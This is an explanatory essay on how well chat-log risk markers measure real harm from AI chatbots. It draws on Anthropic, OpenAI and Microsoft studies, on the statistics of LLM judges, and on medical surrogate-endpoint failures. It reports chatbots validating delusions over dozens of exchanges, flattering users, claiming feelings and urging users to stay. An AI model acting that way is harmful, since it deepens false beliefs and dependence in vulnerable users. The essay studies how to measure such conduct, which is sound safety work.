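# When conversation-level risk markers can stand in for real-world harm from AI

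## What is a conversation-level risk marker, and which harm should it stand for?

A conversation-level risk marker is a feature that researchers score from the text of a person's chat with an AI system and treat as a sign of possible harm to the user. Examples include a chatbot agreeing with a delusion and a user writing about suicide. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have published counts of these markers in their users' conversations. They count markers because the harm, such as a psychotic episode, a broken marriage or a death, happens outside the chat and rarely reaches the company's records. Doctors face the same problem in drug trials, where they measure blood pressure because strokes take a long time to occur, and much of the theory about when a stand-in is good enough comes from medicine.

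*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In an exchange it gives as an illustration, a user thinks a neighbour is spying on them through a smart TV because of a clicking sound and a flickering screen. The chatbot answers that this is "absolutely possible", talks of "telltale signs" and recommends unplugging the TV immediately. The real conversations went further. In one group, the chatbot used phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, while users asked "am I crazy?" and took each answer as proof.

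Someone reading the log of the smart-TV chat can see that the chatbot offered no innocent explanation for a flickering screen, and whether the user objected. They cannot see what happened afterwards. The user may have unplugged the TV and forgotten about it by the weekend, been talked out of the idea by a sister that evening, or gone next door and started a fight. The reader also cannot tell whether the user had believed for years that the neighbour was spying and would have gone on believing it without any chatbot, or whether the neighbour really is spying.

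The chatbot's confirmation of the spying story is the risk marker, or marker for short. A flag is the yes-or-no result of checking whether a marker crosses a set threshold, and it can apply to a message, a conversation or a whole account. The true outcome is the harm we care about, observed independently of the conversation: a hospital admission, or a false belief about the neighbour that the user still holds a month later. A marker becomes a surrogate when someone uses it in place of the true outcome to judge an intervention, which is any deliberate change, such as a new model version or safety prompt. Even a marker that describes conversations accurately may be unsuitable as a surrogate.

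### Warning, tracking and comparing

Developers put markers to three uses, and evidence that supports one of them does little for the others.

Using a marker to warn about a person means acting on a single flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the most serious form of this, in which the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For this use, the marker should be judged by how many of the people it flags would have gone on to do or suffer harm, because each mistaken flag affects a particular person.

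Individual mistakes matter much less when a marker is used to track whether a problem is growing or shrinking across a population. A marker that is wrong about half the people it flags can still detect a doubling in real cases, as long as the share of real cases it catches and the share of its flags that are wrong stay the same from month to month. If these shares drift, the trend can be misleading. For example, if users become more willing to confide in chatbots, the count rises even though nobody is worse off.

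Using a marker to compare model versions means treating it as a surrogate for harm, and this use needs the strongest evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update cut the rate of replies falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% across several mental-health areas. Reading that as a cut in harm requires evidence that fewer users come to harm when a change to the model lowers the marker. Evidence that the marker predicts harm is not enough. For example, people who ask a chatbot about neighbours spying on them may well be more likely than others to end up in hospital, whatever the chatbot answers. Replies confirming their stories would then predict admissions, but a new version that stopped giving those replies would not prevent any.

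### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measures the potential for each of these. Reality distortion potential arises when an exchange could lead the user to false beliefs about the world. Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user delegates moral judgments to the AI ("am I wrong?"). Action distortion potential arises when the user delegates decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to an ex.

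Each kind has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. On the reality scale, a response is mild if a chatbot is asked about 5G towers causing COVID and says there is "a lot of debate." The smart-TV exchange is moderate. Severe covers explicit confirmation of a delusion and prolonged validation, such as 40 messages in which a chatbot treats as credible a user's belief that their husband is poisoning them. High stakes raise the rating, while hedging and objections from the user lower it. Knowing role-play does not count.

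The study also scores four amplifying factors, which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. They are authority projection (treating the AI as a guru or master), emotional attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability (up to and including acute crisis).

The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then acted as the LLM judge (a language model prompted to score conversations for a marker) and rated each remaining conversation on all seven scales. The same model then wrote summaries of what had happened, and software grouped similar summaries.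 The team read descriptions of the groups, but nobody read the conversations themselves.

In Sharma and colleagues' validation, 96.29% of the judge's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. This measure is lenient. A judge that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe cases, and random guessing would land within one level 62.5% of the time if all four levels were equally common. The judge matched the human's rating exactly 74.29% of the time. The difference matters because the study's main results are rates of *severe* potential. If the judge rates a conversation severe and a human would call it moderate, the validation counts the rating as within one level, but the main results count the conversation as a severe case.

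The test set was also small. Its 350 ratings came from 50 conversations with seven ratings each, all in English and all labelled by one person, so we can't tell how often two careful humans would have agreed. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening stage threw out about 12% of those that the full judge rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

The table below gives the main rates, subject to those reservations. "Actualized", in the last column, means that the judge found signs in the transcript that the potential harm had occurred.

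| Kind of distortion | What severe potential looks like | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, across areas of life | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

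Mild potential was far more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind. Severe vulnerability appeared in roughly 1 in 300. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential each day if its rate matched Claude's.

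Potential also rose with each amplifying factor, and mostly rose further as the factor became more severe. This is consistent with vulnerable or dependent users being at greater risk. But the same model scored both potential and the amplifying factors from the same text, so alarming content in a conversation may have raised all the scores at once. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that these factors lead to harm, though it is some reason to keep tracking them.

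### Potential and actualized harm

The step from "potential" to "actualized" distortion resembles the step from marker to outcome. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the judge model also checks whether the transcript contains concrete evidence that the distortion took hold. For reality distortion, a "yes" requires something like a user stating that they acted on a false belief ("I quit my job") or declaring a changed conviction ("I'm convinced now"). Polite interest, such as "that makes sense", does not qualify. The default answer is "unknown".

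In some conversations, users wrote "you've opened my eyes" and appeared to cancel subscriptions, confront supposed conspirators or end relationships. Others sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things".

An actualized rating is still just another marker, because the same model assigns it from the same transcript and no one outside the chat confirms anything. Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that it "cannot directly confirm harm". The team also checked this classifier much less thoroughly than the severity scales. They adjusted the instructions until the model's answers matched their own view of a handful of positive examples, and they could find none for value judgments.

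The rules for marking a conversation as actualized also affect the rates. In the study, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential were marked as actualized, against about one in fifty for action distortion. False beliefs are easier to detect within a conversation than regretted actions, so this gap doesn't show that false beliefs take hold five times as readily as bad actions. A user can state a conviction in the very next message, but to register regret over a text to an ex, they have to send it, suffer for it, and return to the same conversation to say so. For value judgments, the instructions require that the user both absorbed a value from the AI and later disowned it. Few people do both within one chat, so we can infer very little from the study's count of zero about how often this distortion happens.

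Sharma and colleagues argue that their actualized rates are probably a lower bound because users who come to harm and never return leave no record of it. This problem extends well beyond their study. The worst outcomes, such as death or admission to a psychiatric ward, are the most likely to end a user's log, so a user who sends nothing after an alarming conversation may have lost interest or come to serious harm. Even users who do come back may open a new conversation, and the study would not connect the two because it looked at each conversation in isolation.

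The lower-bound argument covers only missed cases, but the judge can also flag distortions where there are none. A belief counts as a distortion only if it is false, and the judge must decide that from the text. This is easy for claims about HIV or the moon landing, but when a user says their husband is poisoning them or a neighbour is spying on them, the judge has only that person's account. Sharma and colleagues reply that an oversensitive classifier would have produced many spurious cases while they were searching for examples. That is a reasonable point, but they could judge those cases only by reading the same transcripts.

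### What users thought of it

Sharma and colleagues ran the same scoring on more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations scored as having moderate or severe distortion potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline, and this held for all three kinds of distortion.

Where the judge found actualized distortion, user ratings fell well below baseline for value judgments and actions but stayed above it for reality distortion. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, were still pleased with the conversation. The low ratings are less informative because regret counts toward the actualized label for values and actions, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs up. The high ratings for reality distortion are more useful. A person who has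 come to believe that the neighbour is spying does not experience this as an error, so user satisfaction cannot serve as the missing outcome, at least for beliefs. A developer who trained a model to please its raters might be rewarding the behaviour it wanted to remove.

The study's only attempt to track a population over time uses these same rated conversations. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to the models. Users may have become more comfortable disclosing problems, or complaints about simple failures may have dwindled as models improved, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. Actualized distortion also rose over the summer but fell at the end of the period,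 while potential did not. Because two markers drawn from the same transcripts diverged within a year, the trend in either one is an unreliable guide to the trend in harm.

### OpenAI's weekly shares

OpenAI's figures, from October 2025, describe something else. The company estimated the share of ChatGPT's users who show certain signs in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
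|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking as well as explicit ones. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.07% of more than 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. By the same calculation, each 0.15% figure is about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods develop, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

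Comparing these numbers with Anthropic's is mostly pointless, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people per week. More importantly, Anthropic's distortion scales concern what passes between the AI and the user, while OpenAI's shares concern the state the user appears to be in. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them use ChatGPT. The 0.07% is an estimate of how many such people are talking to the chatbot, not of how many it made worse or better.

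OpenAI has separate measures for the chatbot's own conduct and uses them to compare versions. On a test set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, an automated grader rated the updated GPT-5 model as complying with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, up from 27% for its predecessor. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on hard mental-health cases counted 39% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed on what counted as undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even this first step, deciding whether a reply was bad, is partly a matter of opinion.

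OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives newer results for model behaviour but no new weekly shares. It reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also notes that a request can look harmless by itself but alarming next to what the same person wrote days earlier, which is a problem for any marker limited to one conversation. To address this, OpenAI has a model write short notes on earlier danger signs and keeps them for a limited time.

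### From reply to harm

Between a chatbot's reply and a hospital bed lie several steps, and markers differ in how far along they reach.

| Step | In the smart-TV case | What the chat log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The chatbot confirms the spying | The whole of it. Reality distortion potential and OpenAI's compliance rates sit here |
| Belief | The user grows surer of it | What the user chooses to write. Actualized reality distortion and OpenAI's signs of psychosis sit mostly here |
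| Action | The user confronts the neighbour | What the user comes back to report, as with actualized action distortion |
| Harm | A fight, an arrest, a hospital admission | Nothing, unless the user returns and describes it |

A conversation can show two neighbouring steps without showing whether one caused the other. Under Anthropic's instructions, a user counts as actualized if they thank the AI for its confirmation and add "I knew they were watching me". Taken literally, those words mean the user already held the belief before the AI confirmed it. The chatbot may have strengthened the belief, or the user may only have reported it, and the log would look much the same in both cases.

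Other researchers start with reported harm and work backwards. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathers 185 reports, 95 of them first-hand. Of the 185, 102 involved delusions and 40 involved persecutory beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses chat logs from people who said they had been harmed to build a list of message types that the researchers expect to accompany harm. This study comes closest to linking conversations to harm, but without logs from people who were unharmed, it can't show which message types distinguish the two groups.

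These reports also bear on which harm a marker should stand for. Only 55 of the 185 reports record that a health professional had seen the person, so a study that relied on medical records could miss most of the harm. Hospital admission is an attractive outcome to measure because it is serious and recorded, but it is also rare and happens late, after many things besides the chatbot's reply have affected the person.

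A lasting false belief is a nearer target. Researchers could measure it by interviewing users some weeks after the chat, and it should be common enough to count in an experiment of realistic size. It is probably the best first choice for comparing how model versions handle delusions, although it wouldn't show how many such beliefs lead to anything worse. It is too mild a harm to use for warnings about individual people. Nobody should call the police just because someone holds a false belief, so a flag that triggers that kind of response has to stand for violence, suicide or an acute breakdown.

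## How well do the markers record what happened in the conversation?

A marker can be wrong because the detector misread the conversation. An LLM judge might flag the smart-TV exchange even though the user was writing a thriller, or miss a real case because the chatbot gave way gradually over forty messages. Because the markers are rare, even a low rate of false flags can produce more false cases than real ones.

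### Why most flags can be false

For now, a real case is a conversation in which a careful human reader would agree that the marker is present, whatever happened to the user afterwards. A detector's sensitivity (called "recall" in machine-learning papers) is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Its positive predictive value ("precision" in machine-learning papers) is the share of its flags that are real cases.

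Suppose a marker is present in 0.1% of conversations, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which most people would call accurate. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 contain the marker, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. The observed rate is about 1.09%, and only about 8% of the flags are correct. A company that published the raw rate would overstate the marker's prevalence about elevenfold.

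OpenAI makes the same point about its own counts. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, it explains, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages shows possible psychosis or mania, but it published that estimate without the sensitivity or specificity of the detectors it used.

For rare markers, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often users see forbidden content. If the true rate is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of acceptable items makes about half of all flags false, while missing a tenth of the real cases lowers the count by only a tenth. Pinterest's team therefore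 tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false flags and treats any sudden rise as suspect until someone has checked the items that caused it.

General-purpose LLM judges often fall far short of that standard. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on conversations that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had posted on Reddit. The configurations wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations, with GPT-5.4 at 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23%. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful, even a judge that wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless ones would produce about 30 false flags for every correct one.

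People probably post their more unusual chats, so judges should do better on ordinary traffic. Anthropic's judge must have done much better, because it rated only 0.076% of conversations as having severe reality distortion potential, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. But if it wrongly flagged 0.04% of conversations, about half of its severe ratings would be wrong, and a validation set of 50 conversations is far too small to rule that out.

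When Pinterest's experts review content that was falsely flagged, they usually find that it is borderline. If the same is true of chat markers, many conversations wrongly marked "severe" are actually moderate, and the inflated count is still informative.

### Correcting the rate

If a company knows its detector's error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate. The observed rate consists of the real cases that the detector catches plus the non-cases that it wrongly flags:

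observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen set out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example above, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which recovers the true rate of 0.1%. The numerator is the small difference between the observed flag rate (1.089%) and the expected rate of false flags (1%), so a slight error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate a lot. The table shows this for the same observed rate.

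| Specificity the company assumes | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01%, which is impossible |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

Sensitivity hardly matters by comparison. Assuming 80% instead of 90% moves the answer from 0.10% to 0.11%.

A company has to estimate specificity from conversations that people have labelled by hand, and it needs a very large number of them when the marker is rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With 1,000 hand-labelled harmless conversations, the margin of error on the corrected rate in this example is about ±0.7 percentage points, seven times the rate itself. Estimating specificity to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 such conversations. Lee and colleagues mostly consider easier problems, such as estimating the share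 of a model's answers that are correct. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers narrow the interval to ten percentage points. That may be precise enough for an exam score, but it is useless for measuring an event that happens once in a thousand conversations.

Epidemiologists ran into this problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when researchers tested residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. About 1.5% tested positive, but the test's false-positive rate was around 0.5%. According to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), a true rate near zero remains plausible given the uncertainty about the test. Reanalyses cited in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* produced estimates from 0% to 3.21%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity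 in prevalence studies* that the standard correction for test error often produces negative rates in such surveys.

The correction doesn't help when a detector flags nothing, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, an LLM judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. A judge's error rates may also differ between the models it evaluates. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that correcting two models' results with the same error rates can then make the worse model look better.

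People can read a random sample of conversations instead of relying on the judge. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, had clinicians review 600 random conversations without seeing the detectors' results. If reviewers find no missed cases in a sample of that size, the usual rule of thumb puts the true rate of misses below 3/600, or 0.5%. That limit is five per thousand conversations, so if real cases occur only once per thousand, the detectors could be missing all of them.

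Pinterest's sampling method makes better use of the readers' time. Dobi and colleagues give items that existing safety models rate as risky a higher chance of selection, then weight each item by the inverse of that chance. The sample therefore contains more violations, but the estimate isn't inflated. A chatbot company could have people label conversations sampled this way. It would still have to include some that look harmless, because otherwise it wouldn't find violations that get low risk scores.

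### Microsoft's eight behaviours

A detector should make fewer mistakes if its target is narrow. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) take this approach at Microsoft in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. Their detector scores only the chatbot's replies, and it checks for eight behaviours rather than judging whether the conversation is harmful. Four are claims about the chatbot itself: that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body or feels emotions. The other four are asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presenting itself as a substitute for other people, promising to agree with the user whatever happens, and helping to violate someone's privacy.

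Real examples are scarce, so the team generated them. A language model wrote prompts and played users to provoke each behaviour in several current chatbots, producing 47,062 usable replies. An LLM judge then voted three times on whether each reply showed each of eight behaviours, and found the behaviour in question in 2.7% of reply-behaviour pairs. A single annotator, as in Anthropic's study, checked 2,959 of these labels and agreed with 92.4%, though agreement fell to 83.1% for the hardest behaviour.

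The detector that performed best works in two stages. First, a classifier that takes little compute picks out candidate replies. It is set to catch at least 90% of real cases on a set of human-labelled replies. An LLM judge then checks only those candidates, and a reply is flagged if the judge also detects the behaviour. On human-labelled replies held back for testing, the two-stage detector had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76, averaged over the eight behaviours, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the judge alone. Adding the first stage removed a fair number of false flags while missing only slightly more real cases, and it cut the number of calls to the judge by 73%. Claims of emotion were the hardest behaviour to detect for every system tested.

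The precision figure would not apply to ordinary use, because Akpinar and colleagues chose their test replies so that the behaviours would be common, and precision falls as real cases become rarer. They also checked flags by hand in two other collections, where the behaviours are also unusually common. Precision was about 97% on a small public set of replies from the delusion chat logs and about 76% on the Replika excerpts.

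WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, comes closer to ordinary traffic, but the flag rates published for it are inconsistent. The cascade reportedly flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone 0.4%, yet the cascade should never flag more than the judge, because it flags a reply only when the judge answers "yes". The 1.5% is also hard to reconcile with another published figure, that the cascade flagged no single behaviour in more than 0.2% of replies. The eight behaviours could together reach 1.5% only if nearly all of them were close to that limit and they almost never occurred in the same reply. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither rate is a safe estimate of how common these behaviours are.

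Role-play caused a different problem. On the Replika excerpts, the judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. About 77% of the flagged replies contained actions written between asterisks, such as "takes your hand", compared with 25% of the unflagged ones. The classifier's training examples excluded role-play, so it had been trained on little of this language. Akpinar and colleagues leave open whether the judge was taking fiction too literally or correctly identifying claims that the classifier missed. Reading more of the text may not settle the question, because a chatbot can write the same action to a lonely user as to a playful one.

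The flags also cluster. In 705 conversations from the delusion logs, a reply that followed one flagged for a behaviour was more likely than a random reply to show that behaviour too, from 3.6 times as likely for claims of emotion to 7.3 times for asking the user to stay. Akpinar and colleagues take this as support for adding up flags over time. It is some support, but flags would also cluster if a few conversations were full of declarations of love and the rest had none, even if no conversation got worse as it went on. Clustering also means that a count of flagged replies can exaggerate the number of people affected, since one long conversation may contain dozens.

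None of this connects the behaviours to harm. Akpinar and colleagues write that finding out which patterns predict bad outcomes for users "requires separate longitudinal validation", and they warn against using the flags to judge individual users.

### Replies, conversations and months of history

A detector's error rate depends on whether it is measured per reply, per conversation or per user. If a detector wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of harmless conversations that contain 50 replies. Over months, it would flag nearly every heavy user. A company that counts flagged users therefore needs to measure the detector's error rate per user.

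Scoring one reply at a time takes little work and shows exactly what the chatbot did, but it misses whatever depends on the earlier exchange. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots for behaviours such as flattery and failing to disclose that they are AI. Besides a large set of opening messages, it includes 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply showed none of these behaviours but a later one did, so checking only first replies would have missed the problem in all of them.

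Models' rankings on opening messages still roughly predicted their rankings on conversations, with a correlation of 0.73 across 15 models. But some models ranked very differently on the two. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening messages but fourteenth on conversations, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in conversations. Someone choosing between two models could easily pick the wrong one by looking only at first replies.

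*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that later replies differ. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (such as psychosis, mania or depression) with one of six aims (such as having a belief confirmed). Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations in total. An LLM judge rated every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

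Ratings rose with turn number, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The simulated user was trying to provoke a failure, so part of the rise may reflect its persistence. Conversations also stopped once it judged that it had succeeded, so many ended on a bad reply. The rise is therefore a poor guide to how fast ordinary conversations deteriorate. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that earlier replies affect later ones. The team replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unaltered copy, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

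Scoring a whole conversation accounts for this build-up, but a single score doesn't show the order of events. Some of the simulated conversations became concerning and then recovered, while others went wrong at the start and stayed that way. The average of the reply ratings correlated at 0.87 with a separate rating of the whole conversation, so the choice between them may not matter much for ranking chatbots. The choice matters more to someone investigating where a conversation went wrong, or whether the chatbot corrected itself before the user left.

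Even a perfect reading of one conversation misses a risk spread over several. In OpenAI's tests of multi-conversation scenarios, the update that introduced notes on danger signs from earlier conversations improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in a note can affect how the chatbot interprets the next conversation. Months of history would also show patterns that no single chat contains, such as a user gradually ceasing to mention friends, but would still leave out whatever the user told another chatbot or told no one. Using that history also requires the company to keep and search very private records.

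Longer units don't remove disagreement about what counts as concerning. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' validation, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is an easy standard to meet when clinicians agree so little. Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires a right answer to compare against, and a single exchange may not have one.

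Random disagreement largely cancels out over hundreds of conversations, so the audit can still compare chatbots, but shared mistakes remain. Two judge models from different companies correlated at 0.91 in their overall ratings of conversations, which could mean that both are reliable or that both make the same mistakes. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they designed the audit to compare models, not to predict what will happen to an individual.

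### A proxy of a proxy

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 68% rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges. Their more fundamental criticism is that benchmarks have a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which a set of test scenarios stands in for safety and a score stands in for the model's behaviour in those scenarios. Each substitution can leave something out, so halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm.

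Yu and colleagues want scores to be combined with information about real use. To try this, they tested chatbots on invented mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave inadequate replies equally often, in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mostly because Yu and colleagues estimated that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. The burden estimate is useful for deciding where to look first, but it is an estimate of exposure, and Yu and colleagues say it does not give the probability of harm.

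Chat markers have the same structure, in which a judge's label stands in for a behaviour and the behaviour stands in for harm. Akpinar and colleagues keep the two steps apart. They choose behaviours with a plausible route to harm, define them narrowly, and then show that a detector can find them. This works well for the step from label to behaviour, because people can check whether a chatbot claimed to have had a childhood. A company can also reduce such claims without waiting for a theory of how they affect users.

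But narrow definitions can miss harmful replies. Akpinar and colleagues chose their eight behaviours partly because a detector can score them from a single reply, and the most damaging behaviours may not be detectable that way. In the smart-TV example, the chatbot called the spying "absolutely possible" but didn't claim feelings, ask for loyalty or promise to agree in future, so even a perfect detector of all eight behaviours would not have flagged the reply.

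## Why did trusted stand-ins fail in medicine, and why did some hold?

Doctors have prescribed drugs that killed patients because they trusted surrogates that they could measure far more accurately than anyone can score a chat. In the best-known case, the surrogate was a count of irregular heartbeats, which a portable monitor can record one by one.

### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and one of the lower chambers may then contract before it has filled with blood. According to the standard account, given in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these extra beats worried doctors because they pump too little blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Patients with extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide,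 suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. Over a quarter of a million Americans a year received the drugs after a heart attack, according to Fleming and Powers (2012) in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those whose irregular beats fell sharply (by 80% to 90%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*) were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

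The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final death totals by cause after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

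About 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but in these final counts the rate was about 2.4 times as high as on placebo.

Failure to suppress the extra beats couldn't explain the deaths, because every patient in the comparison had already shown a large drop in those beats. Fainting, heart failure, non-fatal heart attacks and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in both groups, so a safety team that tracked these problems but not deaths would have found nothing wrong.

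The researchers did not know how the drugs killed people. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo, although non-fatal heart attacks were no more common. This suggests the drugs may have left hearts less able to survive another attack. The researchers continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that too in August 1991 because of excess deaths.

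Doctors can also generalize too far from a failure. CAST enrolled a narrow, high-risk group, so its result can't show what flecainide does to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied that result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence of harm.

### Torcetrapib, fluoride and interferon gamma

People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol in their blood have less heart disease, and some people in Japan had extremely high HDL because they lacked a working version of a protein called CETP. These findings led drug companies to try blocking CETP in other people, and the leading candidate drug was torcetrapib (Rader, 2007, *Illuminating HDL*).

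*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial in which 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease took either torcetrapib plus a statin (a standard cholesterol-lowering drug) or the statin alone. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by 25%, both changes that doctors wanted. But 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib had a major cardiovascular event such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.0% on the statin alone, and 1.2% died compared with 0.8%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). The researchers had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped after about a year and a half.

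Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that affects salt balance and blood vessels. Other CETP blockers did not raise blood pressure, so Rader attributes these effects to the torcetrapib molecule and thinks they probably contributed to the heart deaths. They do not explain the other excess deaths well. Cancer killed 24 patients in the torcetrapib group and 14 in the comparison group, and infection killed 9 and none. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

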